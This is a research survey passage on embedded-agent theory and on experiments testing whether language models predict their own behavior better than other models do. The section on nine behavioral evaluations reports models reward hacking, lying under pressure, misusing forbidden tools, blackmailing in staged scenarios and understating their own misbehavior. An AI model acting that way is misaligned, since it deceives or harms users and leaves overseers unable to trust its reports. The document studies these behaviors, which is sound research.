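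Their ideal agent plans the best course of action using only its environment model, not its self-model. They also define versions that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on the self-model after that, much as Self-AIXI does after a single step.

### How the true universe gets onto the list

The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its hypotheses include the true universe, which contains the agent itself and its calculations with ρ. If the hypotheses are all the universes that ordinary programs can generate, an agent that plans with their average is too hard to compute to be part of any of them, so it has the same problem as AIXI.

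Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways. The first, following Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, lets the programs consult a reflective oracle. The second uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about whether ρ itself gives the next bit of a history a probability greater than *q*. Because ρ is an average over programs that can consult the device, the device's answers depend on programs that depend on those answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent version of the device exists. As with the reflective oracle, it may answer at random when the probability is exactly *q*.

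The new device has the advantage over the reflective oracle that a program that never finishes contributes nothing to ρ, and no one has to make up an answer for it. But before producing each bit of output, a program must fix how many times it will consult the device, which rules out planning over an unlimited future. All the agents must also start from the same weights, whereas with a reflective oracle they can start from different ones.

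With either device, the agent's list of possible universes includes the one that contains the agent. The agent's predictions then converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities of its observations and its own actions. This holds even for the agent that never uses its self-model to choose actions.

Convergence is also fast. The previous section's bound on prediction penalties was of little use for Emmy because all her hypotheses were false, but with the reflective oracle, one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If the true universe starts with a weight of one in a million, the agent's expected total penalty is at most about 20 bits higher than that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities.

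An agent whose predictions all come true may still act badly. If it believes that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, it never departs, so it never finds out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic behavior, some set of beliefs makes that behavior look optimal and is never contradicted by the agent's experience. They add that embedded agents may be more prone to this than others, since they can take the departure itself as a sign that they live in a bad universe.

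### The comparison with transformers

Meulemans and colleagues liken their agent to current AI systems, which also predict a single sequence containing both their own outputs and outside inputs. The agents in the theory avoid endlessly simulating each other by consulting a device whose answers are already consistent. A transformer avoids this because it can predict agents that are predicting each other without running them, using a fixed amount of computation to produce a probability for the next token.

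But a transformer's answers may be inconsistent, depending on what it learned, whereas the inductor's are consistent by definition. If a transformer had to type a prediction into the previous section's contrary program, it would answer promptly, but the answer would be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can help an imperfect predictor by working through a few rounds of "I predict that you predict". In their view, this reasoning adds computation but no information, and an ideal agent would not need it.

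Transformers also learn differently from the ideal agent, which updates its weights by Bayes' rule over one unbroken life. Transformer training does not explicitly use Bayes' rule, and it draws on huge collections of separate texts. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem whether such training can approximate the predictions their theory guarantees.

### The cost

All the agents in this section except the logical inductor have unlimited computing power, and most of them also consult an oracle, a device that no computer can fully reproduce. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the laws of physics can consult the oracle too. AIXI is more powerful than every world it considers, while their agent is exactly as powerful as its world. The theory answers the argument from self-reference by showing that an agent with unlimited computing power can have correct beliefs about a world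 that includes itself. It does not answer the argument from size, because Emmy is less powerful than her world.

The agents also need to share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call the result a "precomputed consistency" because the oracle determines in advance what the agents would otherwise have to work out about one another. Agents that meet in the real world share no oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues list finding a way for them to reach even roughly consistent predictions as future work.

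Wyeth and Hutter still think that the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency. An ordinary computer can approximate one such oracle, and therefore the agent too, using a program that can stop at any time and give its best answer so far. Nobody has shown that the original AIXI can be approximated this way. They see unlimited computation as the reflective version's one serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would deal with improving itself. They are less convinced by Orseau and Ring's most extreme definition, in which the agent is just a set of bits in the environment. They think this definition seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

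Meulemans and colleagues expect that any system someone could build would lose the grain of truth. They don't know whether its predictions would then get slightly or much worse.

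## Experiments in which models predict themselves better than other models do

The agents in the theory predict their own actions correctly because they can consult a device whose answers are already consistent. Language models have no such device, so researchers have to test their self-predictions by experiment. A correct self-report is not enough to show privileged access. A model that says it is GPT-4o probably got this from its training examples or its prompt. Experimenters therefore compare self-prediction with cross-prediction, in which another model predicts the first model's behavior. Binder and colleagues made this comparison in October 2024, and their result is still the main evidence for privileged access.

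### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues used twelve datasets of short prompts. In some, the model has to finish a sentence from Wikipedia or continue a list of animals or numbers. Others contain exam questions, or decisions such as whether a company should charge its customers for software updates.

They ran each model on a set of prompts and recorded a property of each answer, such as its second character. If the model continued the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", the training example was the question of what the second character of its response to that prompt would have been, with "o" as the correct answer. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such examples from six of the datasets and tested it on the other six. Those contained different kinds of prompts, so memorizing the training examples would not help much. As in the Mount Fuji item, the model had to answer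 without a chain of thought.

Before they were trained to predict their own behavior, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Even the trained GPT-4o did not beat the guessing baseline on some properties of its answers, such as the third word.

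A score of 49% looks low for a model that could in principle work out its answer and then identify the property it was asked about. A reader made this point in the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about the paper, and thought that a model with real access to itself should learn to do this during training. Spelling may explain some of the errors, since a model that processes tokens can work out the answer "Togo" and still get its second letter wrong, but Binder's coauthors pointed out in the same discussion that many of the tasks do not involve letters. If the trained models have access to their own answers, that access is unreliable.

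Another doubt, noted by Singh and colleagues, is that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing an ability the model already had. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do after training, which may differ from what it can do without that training when a user asks it about itself. This doubt does not affect the comparison with another model, because that model gets the same training.

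### The same examples for another model

Binder and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict its own behavior, then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's behavior using the same number and mix of examples. Both models had seen the same evidence about Llama, but only Llama could also draw on whatever produces its answers. On the held-out datasets, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o.

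Binder and colleagues found that Llama predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. To check whether GPT-4o was just worse at learning this kind of task, they swapped the roles. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama, after training on GPT-4o's behavior, was correct 36.6% of the time, a gap of 13 points. If one model were just the better learner, it should have been the better predictor of both, but each was better at predicting itself.

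A lack of examples probably doesn't explain the outsider's lower accuracy, because cross-prediction leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The outsider might have needed more examples because it had to learn another model's habits, whereas a model that can look up its own answer needs few to learn what is being asked. Binder and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-4, with 36.2% for cross-prediction against 49.6% for self-prediction.

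Another possible explanation is that self-prediction training changes the behavior being predicted. If training made Llama's answers more uniform, they would be easier to predict, and Llama's score would rise without any self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues found that training did shift Llama's behavior slightly, so they trained and scored GPT-4o, the outside predictor, on Llama's behavior after that training. Any simplification would then have helped GPT-4o as well.

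Models do not always predict themselves better than other models do. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. Binder's coauthors wrote in the LessWrong discussion that, before any training, Llama 70B predicted GPT-3.5 better than GPT-3.5 predicted itself, and GPT-4 was only slightly better at predicting itself than other models were at predicting it. They added that if they had done the project a year earlier, they would have found nothing that looked introspective.

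These controls rule out a weak learner, a shortage of examples and a change in the target, but they leave three gaps:

- An outsider's failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible for outsiders. Binder and colleagues say so themselves, and a commenter suggested repeating the test with an outsider far more capable than any of the models it predicts.
- The outsider learned from thin evidence. It saw that the second character was "o" but never saw "Togo". Someone with transcripts of Llama's full answers might have learned much more about how Llama completes lists, even from fewer examples.
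- Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models that behave differently, so the test doesn't reveal how well a close relative of the target would do.

The wording may also have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. The questions were about what "you" would have answered, which is natural when Llama predicts itself but odd when GPT-4o predicts Llama. A commenter proposed asking both models about "model X" instead. But GPT-4o had thousands of examples to learn the convention from, so the wording is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap.

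### Probabilities and changed behavior

The training examples contained only one answer per prompt, the one the model gives at temperature 0. They did not include how often the model gives each answer at temperature 1, which a well-calibrated prediction has to match.

Binder and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual probabilities. Self-prediction training reduced it from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The self-trained model had therefore learned something about its own behavior that the examples did not contain.

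The model might have made well-calibrated predictions without representing its own probabilities. A commenter on LessWrong compared it to a random number generator. Anyone can get the right distribution of last digits by running the generator repeatedly and keeping only the last digit, without knowing how it works. Similarly, if a model predicts by working out an answer and extracting a property of it, its predictions will vary as much as its answers do. Good calibration is evidence that the predictions and answers have a common source, but it doesn't show that the model knows how variable it is.

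A second test checked whether a trained model predicts its current behavior or recalls what it learned about itself. If the 30,000 examples had taught the model a list of facts about its habits, those facts would go out of date when the habits changed. Binder and colleagues therefore took a model that could already predict itself and fine-tuned it again on ordinary prompts paired with answers from a different language model. This second training contained no questions about the model's own behavior. It changed the model's answers both to the training prompts and to other prompts.

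They then asked the model about its behavior on those other prompts and compared the predictions with both its new and its old behavior. The predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The self-predictions had changed with the behavior, even though nobody had told the model how its behavior was different.

Binder and colleagues argue that another model could hardly have predicted the changed behavior as well, because training it on the same new answers would probably not have changed it in the same way on prompts it had never seen. They call this evidence indirect because it depends on that assumption. The model still mispredicted its new behavior almost two thirds of the time, so its self-predictions were far from fully updated.

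### What the hypothetical question asks

The most developed objection in the LessWrong discussion came from a commenter called Thane, who argued that fine-tuning may teach a model to ignore the words "if you were asked" and just answer "What is the second letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?" The model would then predict itself better than another model would, because it would only have to answer the same question in the same way twice. On this view, the models learned to work through two steps without writing down the first, as they already do when asked for the mother of the 42nd US president.

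Binder's coauthors accepted much of this. They agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter, and said they had suggested such a simple mechanism themselves. But they replied that the source of the facts matters. Any capable model can learn from ordinary text that Bill Clinton was the 42nd president and who his mother was, and then combine the two facts. No text records what Llama would write after "Fiji", and GPT-4o could not work it out from examples of Llama's behavior.

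They also argued that such predictions can be informative. The second letter of "Togo" reveals little about a model, but a model's correct prediction that it would choose the wealth-seeking option gives information about its values. People learn about themselves in a similar way when they imagine whether they would pull the lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save several.

Both sides agree that models predict themselves better than other models do, but they disagree about whether to call this "introspection". Thane wanted to see a model use high-level facts about itself, such as that it dislikes violent films, to predict that it would pan a particular film. Lindsey, who takes a middle position, thinks a model can model itself better than it models others because it has access to the abstractions it has learned. He thinks this doesn't show that the model is aware of its own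 processing.

### Self-prediction without special training

If fine-tuning can install the ability, it would be useful to know whether models have any advantage without it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested ten models that they had not trained for the purpose, on 796 questions of four kinds:

- The model predicts a particular word of its answer to a prompt, anywhere from the first to the tenth.
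- The model reads an ethical dilemma and predicts, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning.
- The model sees one of its own answers and picks, from five versions of a question, the one that led to it.
- The model writes ten indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model has to guess the word.

The models also made these predictions about each other. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real difference). The fourth task contributed little to this result because nearly every model scored above 90% on it.

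This result answers the worry about fine-tuning, but it lacks the control that made the earlier experiment strong, because the other models had never seen records of the target's behavior. The target would probably predict itself better than those models could even without privileged access. For example, it might recognize its own style when matching an answer to a question.

Naphade and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond to the dilemmas in three conditions. It chose after reasoning in the first, chose immediately in the second, and in the third predicted, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. The researchers conclude that models have access to what they would decide after reasoning.

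Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, offers another explanation. The model spread its attention more evenly over the text when asked to predict its choice than when asked simply to choose. They suggest that this makes it consider the dilemma more broadly, as it would when reasoning. If so, asking for a prediction may just have produced a better quick judgment. They did not test whether another model could have predicted GPT-5.2's reasoned choices equally well.

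In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a model that had only practiced making choices learned to describe the preferences behind them, but the study did not compare its descriptions with another model's.

### Explanations that help an observer

A model can also reveal something about itself by explaining an answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether such explanations help another model predict the first one's answers. For example, a model reads a description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. A second model sees this decision and guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If age was decisive and the explanation says so, the second guess should be more accurate.

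The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 36.5% when averaged over five predictors.

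Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. They included the three best models of each family and used predictors from neither family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations | Difference in points |
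|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Some differences don't match the columns exactly because of rounding. Self-explanations were more helpful in every family, and the differences are small but too consistent to be chance. About nine tenths of the benefit came from having a good explanation of the same answer, regardless of which model wrote it. If a predictor without an explanation is wrong 30% of the time, an extra 3 points of gain means about one more correct prediction per hundred.

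A model that reasons in writing before it answers might explain itself better only because it can reread its reasoning. Gemma 3, the only family in the comparison that does not reason first, had the smallest advantage, but it was still clearly above zero. The researchers take this as evidence of introspection.

The other family's model, however, was asked to explain only its own answer, which happened to match the first model's. Two doctors can agree that a patient has heart disease, one because of his age and the other because of his chest pain, and each doctor's reasons will be more useful than the other's for predicting how that doctor judges the next patient. So the test shows that explanations carry information about the particular model that gives them. It doesn't show whether an outsider could get this information from the model's behavior, because no outsider studied a record of its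 decisions. Even a simple statistical analysis of a few thousand decisions might reveal how much weight the model gives to age.

In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five predictors into guessing wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and explained that when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

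### Training models to explain their computations

In the tests of models without extra training, the outside model had less information than the model it was predicting. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave both the same training, as in the 2024 experiment, but asked about what happens inside the model as well as about its answers. They used established methods for analyzing networks to produce the correct explanations, then fine-tuned several models to reproduce them. They call the model being explained the target and the model that learns to explain it the explainer. They hypothesized that a target is its own best explainer.

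In Li and colleagues' first task, the explainer describes a feature, which is a pattern in the target's activations that tends to appear with a certain kind of input. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". They inserted the feature into the explainer's input as if it were a token, and another model graded the description from 0 to 100 against a reference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 when explaining its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 when explaining Llama's. A baseline that copied the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5.

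Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, worse than the target, although it has almost nine times as many weights. Its activations have a different format, so it had to learn a translation from the target's format during training. When Li and colleagues gave it a translation prepared in advance, its score rose to 74.1. Two close relatives of the target matched its score. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further to follow instructions scored 77.1.

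Li and colleagues report that a model explains a target model better the more its activations resemble the target's, so the advantage in this task is shared by models with similar activations. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since a model's layers already work with activations in that model's own format, while any other model has to translate them first. In their view, the advantage is not evidence for or against the model monitoring itself.

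The size of the advantage also depends on the amount of training. With less than 1% of the training data, Llama, the target, had already reached 71% of its final score and Qwen only 35%, or roughly 54 and 25 points. That gap of almost 30 points shrank to 6 with all the data. In the 2024 experiment the outsider stopped improving well short of the target, but here it made up most of the difference. For describing features, the target's advantage seems to be largely that it needs less training data.

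In the second task, the experimenter intervenes on the target as it processes "Paris is the capital of", replacing some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer changes and, if so, to what. The target this time was Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen got both parts right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without training, Qwen's score was 5.0%.

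The third task comes closest to ordinary self-prediction. Li and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and if so, to what. After training on the same examples, Qwen was completely right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Llama had explained its own features better than Qwen did, so Qwen's lead here is unlikely to mean that it is better at explaining in general.

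The argument from architecture is weaker against this result, because both explainers read plain text and neither had to translate activations. The 25-point gap is also much wider than the 10-point gap in the second task. But Qwen might work out its answer with and without the hint and compare the two, in which case the result is evidence of the same kind of access as the prediction that the second letter of "Togo" is "o".

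Training greatly improved Qwen's performance on this task too. Before training, Qwen was completely right only 8.9% of the time. It said that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had arranged for the true figure to be about half. A denial by a model without this training that a hint influenced it is therefore very weak evidence.

Fine-tuning made Qwen slightly different from the original model it was trained to explain, so strictly speaking it was not explaining itself. Li and colleagues accept this because they want explanations of models that already exist. Binder and colleagues had avoided the problem by scoring each model against its own behavior after training.

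Later experiments have not always found an advantage. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models explained their own and each other's behavior, and neither was consistently better at explaining itself. Success seemed to depend at least as much on the explainer's capability as on whether it was explaining its own behavior.

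## Experiments in which self-predictions describe AI models in general

A model that predicts itself better than GPT-4o does may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that GPT-4o lacks, or it may do better only because it resembles itself more closely than GPT-4o does. Someone guessing which films her identical twin would enjoy will do better than a stranger, even though she can't see into her twin's mind. Since 2025, several research groups have designed tests to tell these explanations apart, and most found no sign of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still lists privileged access as one of four hypotheses at the core of the field.

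### Grammar judgments and the similarity objection

Linguists learn what speakers know about grammar largely by asking them whether a sentence sounds right. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether this works for language models. Researchers can also measure a model's grammatical knowledge without asking it, because a model assigns a probability to every sentence. A model that has learned how verbs agree with nouns gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table".

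For each pair of sentences, they calculated two preferences:

- direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)
- stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), measured after a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

The researchers averaged each model's stated preference over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any habit of answering "1". The 21 models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights and were not fine-tuned for the task. The analysis covered only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs on which nearly all models agree can't show whether a model has knowledge specific to itself.

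Both measures showed the models preferring the grammatical sentence more often than chance. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better by probability, and larger ones did better when asked. But the correlation between a model's stated and direct preferences was weak, never exceeding 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Even if a model's answers about grammar match its own probabilities only weakly, they could still match them better than they match another model's. Song and colleagues argue that this alone would not be evidence of introspection. A model could answer grammar questions from a general knowledge of English, without consulting its own probabilities, and its answers would still fit the probabilities of any model that learned English from similar text in a similar way. They could fit its own probabilities best because no model is more similar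 to it than itself. The test is therefore whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts a very similar model.

Song and colleagues' study included near-twins, which are versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights. The models' answers fit their own probabilities no better than those of their near-twins. The fit was significantly worse only for unrelated models, and by just 0.03. The researchers then adjusted for similarity, measured by how closely two models' direct preferences agreed. After the adjustment, the models' answers fit their own probabilities slightly worse than expected, whereas privileged access would have made the fit better than expected.

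In a second experiment, models chose which of two words better continues a text. Some texts came from Wikipedia or from news articles that most of the models had not seen in training. Others were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words, which have no correct continuation, so models could not agree just by being right. The result was the same for every kind of text.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they had fine-tuned their models to predict themselves and had not controlled for similarity. The two studies are consistent on models without this fine-tuning, since Binder and colleagues' models also did no better than guessing before it. The studies also asked different kinds of questions. A model can properly answer Song and colleagues' question, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", without considering what it would write itself,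 just as an editor can mark a phrase as wrong that she uses every day. The experiment therefore shows that models don't use their own probabilities when asked about language, but they might still do so when asked about themselves.

The similarity objection also applies to experiments that asked models about themselves. Binder and colleagues did not include closely related models in their comparison, but Li and colleagues tested such models in their feature task and found that they performed as well as the target. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the substitute explanations all came from other model families, so explanations from other models in the same family may have the same small advantage as a model's own.

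If a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from the abstractions it has learned, as Lindsey thinks, then similarity is a form of privileged access, though one that a nearly identical model would share. That other model would then be as good a source of predictions as the model itself.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Definitions of introspection differ in how much more accurate a self-report must be than an outsider's guess. Comșa and Shanahan proposed a lenient definition in 2025, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. As an example, they had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature setting was high or low.

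Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he correctly reports a fever, the fever has caused an accurate report, but he has only read a thermometer that anyone in the room could read. The researchers propose defining introspection in AI as a process that yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

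The clause about computation matters because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the copy and see what it does. Without that clause, a model that simulated its own answer would never count as introspecting, however accurate it was. The definition requires the model to be more reliable than outsiders, but not perfectly reliable.

Song and colleagues repeated the elephant test with four models from OpenAI and Google at 21 temperature settings. Each prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). Every model almost always judged its temperature to be high after writing a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models were judging the style that the instructions had asked for.

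In a second study, the models judged sentences written at clearly low or high settings. Either a model judged its own sentence right after writing it, or the same model or a different one judged it later, given the sentence and the instructions. None of these judgments were better than chance, and models judging right after writing did no better than those judging later. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) contrasts such cases with hunger, which people can recognize without observing their own behavior.

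A model that wrote a sentence could have used its own word probabilities to help infer the temperature. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the setting itself does not appear in the activations. But a sentence written at a high temperature contains more words to which the writer assigned a low probability, and no other model can compute those probabilities as exactly. The models apparently did not use this information.

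### Nine kinds of behavior

Neither grammar nor temperature is what people most want to ask a model about. Blandfort and Pawar asked about conduct. Their sycophancy test, in which a user pushes back against correct answers to exam questions, is one of nine evaluations. The other eight measure:

- accuracy on the same exam questions
- reward hacking, where an exam displays the points for each option and awards the most for one that the model believes is wrong
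- discrimination, or how much a person's age, sex or race changes decisions about loans, jobs or parole
- misuse of a forbidden tool under growing pressure to finish a task
- violations of company policy by a model acting as an airline's service agent, with a customer who keeps insisting
- handovers to a human colleague in those same airline conversations
- lies under pressure, where the model asserts something it has rejected when asked neutrally
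- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die, in staged scenarios where the model's goals are under threat

Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the academic subjects of exam questions, and the researchers measured how often the model misbehaved in each. They asked the model to predict these rates with questions such as "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so it reflects how well the model identifies the conditions in which it misbehaves more. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

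Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each tested with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries. They used one part of the data to choose the best wording for each type of question, then scored the predictions once on the rest. They had written down thirteen expected outcomes beforehand, of which nine occurred and one partly did.

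The main results, averaged over models and evaluations, were:

| Who predicts, and from what | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| An outside model, given the same rates | +0.28 |
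| The model, about itself, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, shown the same questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, shown the same questions (averaged) | +0.35 |
| No prediction by any model, just the other models' measured behavior (averaged) | +0.53 |

Direct self-reports barely predicted the models' behavior. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. Predictions improved when the models saw the exact questions, but their correlation with actual behavior was still less than a third of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

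### Removing the self from the question

The first control changed only whom the question was about. When the test questions were visible, asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behavior as well as asking about the model itself. Given the margin of error, any advantage from asking about the model itself was at most about 0.03.

A model reading a scenario addressed to "you" might simulate itself and answer a final question about AI agents in general as if it were about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the surrounding text in the third person. On the data they had used for tuning, the scores were then +0.37 for the question about the model and +0.38 for the one about AI agents.

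The second control predicted each model's behavior from the average of the other models' answers about themselves, and this did better than the model's own answers. Part of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. For a fairer, one-to-one comparison, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with the behavior of every model in the study. With constant answers excluded, the answers correlated with the model's own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25, a self-advantage of 0.02.

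Even this small advantage may not be knowledge about the self. On the tuning data, models also predicted how well other models, identified by name, would do on the exam questions. These predictions fit the predicting model's own accuracy (+0.28) better than the named model's accuracy (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar think that reading a question triggers the model's own attempt to answer it, which then influences its prediction about any model. They call this a kind of privileged information, but it resembles self-simulation more than self-description, since the models also used it when predicting others.

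A third control concerned the value of a track record. Given a model's measured rates in some conditions, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the remaining ones better than the model itself did. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been better at reading such records, so Blandfort and Pawar had six models read their own records and one another's. The models predicted about equally well from their own records (+0.24) and from another model's (+0.25), so the useful information was in the record and available to any of the models.

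### Where there is something to know

These comparisons can reveal self-knowledge only where models differ. If every model is weak in the same exam subjects, one that knows which subjects are hard for AI will predict itself perfectly well, and so will any outsider. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behavior is specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given the measurement noise. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, other models' behavior accounts for about 44% of the reliably measurable variation, leaving 56% specific to the model.

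The share was about 4% for exam accuracy and 10% for reward hacking, so the lack of a self-advantage on those evaluations is not very informative. It was about 97% for the airline agent's policy violations, but there the models saw only the start of each conversation and had to predict the rest of a long exchange with an insistent customer. The correlations for that evaluation are also based on only seven conditions per model.

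The discrimination evaluation is the most informative because about 76% of the variation is specific to the model, there are 33 conditions, and the models saw the full text of every question. The question about the model itself and the one about AI agents in general both scored +0.26. The models' self-predictions contained some information that the other models' average behavior did not, but Blandfort and Pawar don't count this as self-knowledge because the general question did equally well.

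The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could predict, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it could not report. The method also leaves out behavior that never varies, because it correlates differences between conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not blackmail, leak or let anyone die in any of the 24 staged conditions, with 20 runs of each, so these cases dropped out even though a prediction of 0% would have been exactly right. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether such models behaved well by disposition or because they recognized a test.

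### The flattering shift

Asking models about themselves did consistently shift their predictions in their own favor. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower on average than the rate they predicted for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact questions. Models also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves, so the shift was not just a habit of giving low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results and present it as descriptive.

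The self-reports were too low for all six kinds of misbehavior, by as much as 42 points for the misuse of forbidden tools. Answers to the generic question were less biased, but their average error in estimating the rates was 27 points, compared with 25 for the self-reports. On reward hacking, models underestimated their own rate by only 2 points and overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31.

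The wording of the question seems to matter because "would you" prompts models to state a policy. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of different phrasings, 72% of individual answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about a typical AI assistant. The answers also became more flattering as the question made the behavior sound worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward hacking rate of 75% from a vague description of the test, but 0% when the description said that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points.

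Survey researchers can get people to admit embarrassing behaviors by showing them a list and asking only how many apply, so nobody has to say which. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on six models, and the resulting predictions had zero correlation with the models' actual behavior. If the models had been hiding accurate self-knowledge out of something like embarrassment, this method might have revealed some of it. Blandfort and Pawar caution that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

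### Larger and newer models

More capable models did not clearly give better self-reports. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation for frontier models' self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for smaller models'. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, models that did better on the exam questions also tended to give better self-reports (+0.48), but with so few entries this could easily be chance.

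When frontier models improved, they got better at predicting AI assistants in general. Their predictions fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as they fit their own. Reasoning before answering helped two of the three frontier models predict themselves from the exact questions, but it helped just as much with the generic question.

Blandfort and Pawar think that text about AI assistants gives models a shared picture of how assistants behave, and that nothing in training rewards models for tracking their own tendencies. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior did teach them some narrow self-predictions, but it also changed the behavior they were predicting.

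In *Would this change your answer?*, training also made both models much better at judging new claims about their own behavior, even claims from a different source. But neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did.

*AgentHabit* (2026) tested 14 models on everyday tasks and also found their self-reports only somewhat informative. The models described their typical behavior by answering 23 multiple-choice questions, such as what they do when they cannot satisfy all of a user's requests. Their answers matched their most common behavior 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A model that knew only what most AI agents do would also beat random guessing, so this result is not clear evidence of self-knowledge.

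Self-reports can look more accurate when models can still see them as they act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' stated intentions substantially predicted their behavior when both occurred in the same session. The models may have known what they would do, or they may have read their earlier statements and acted accordingly, which would require no self-knowledge.

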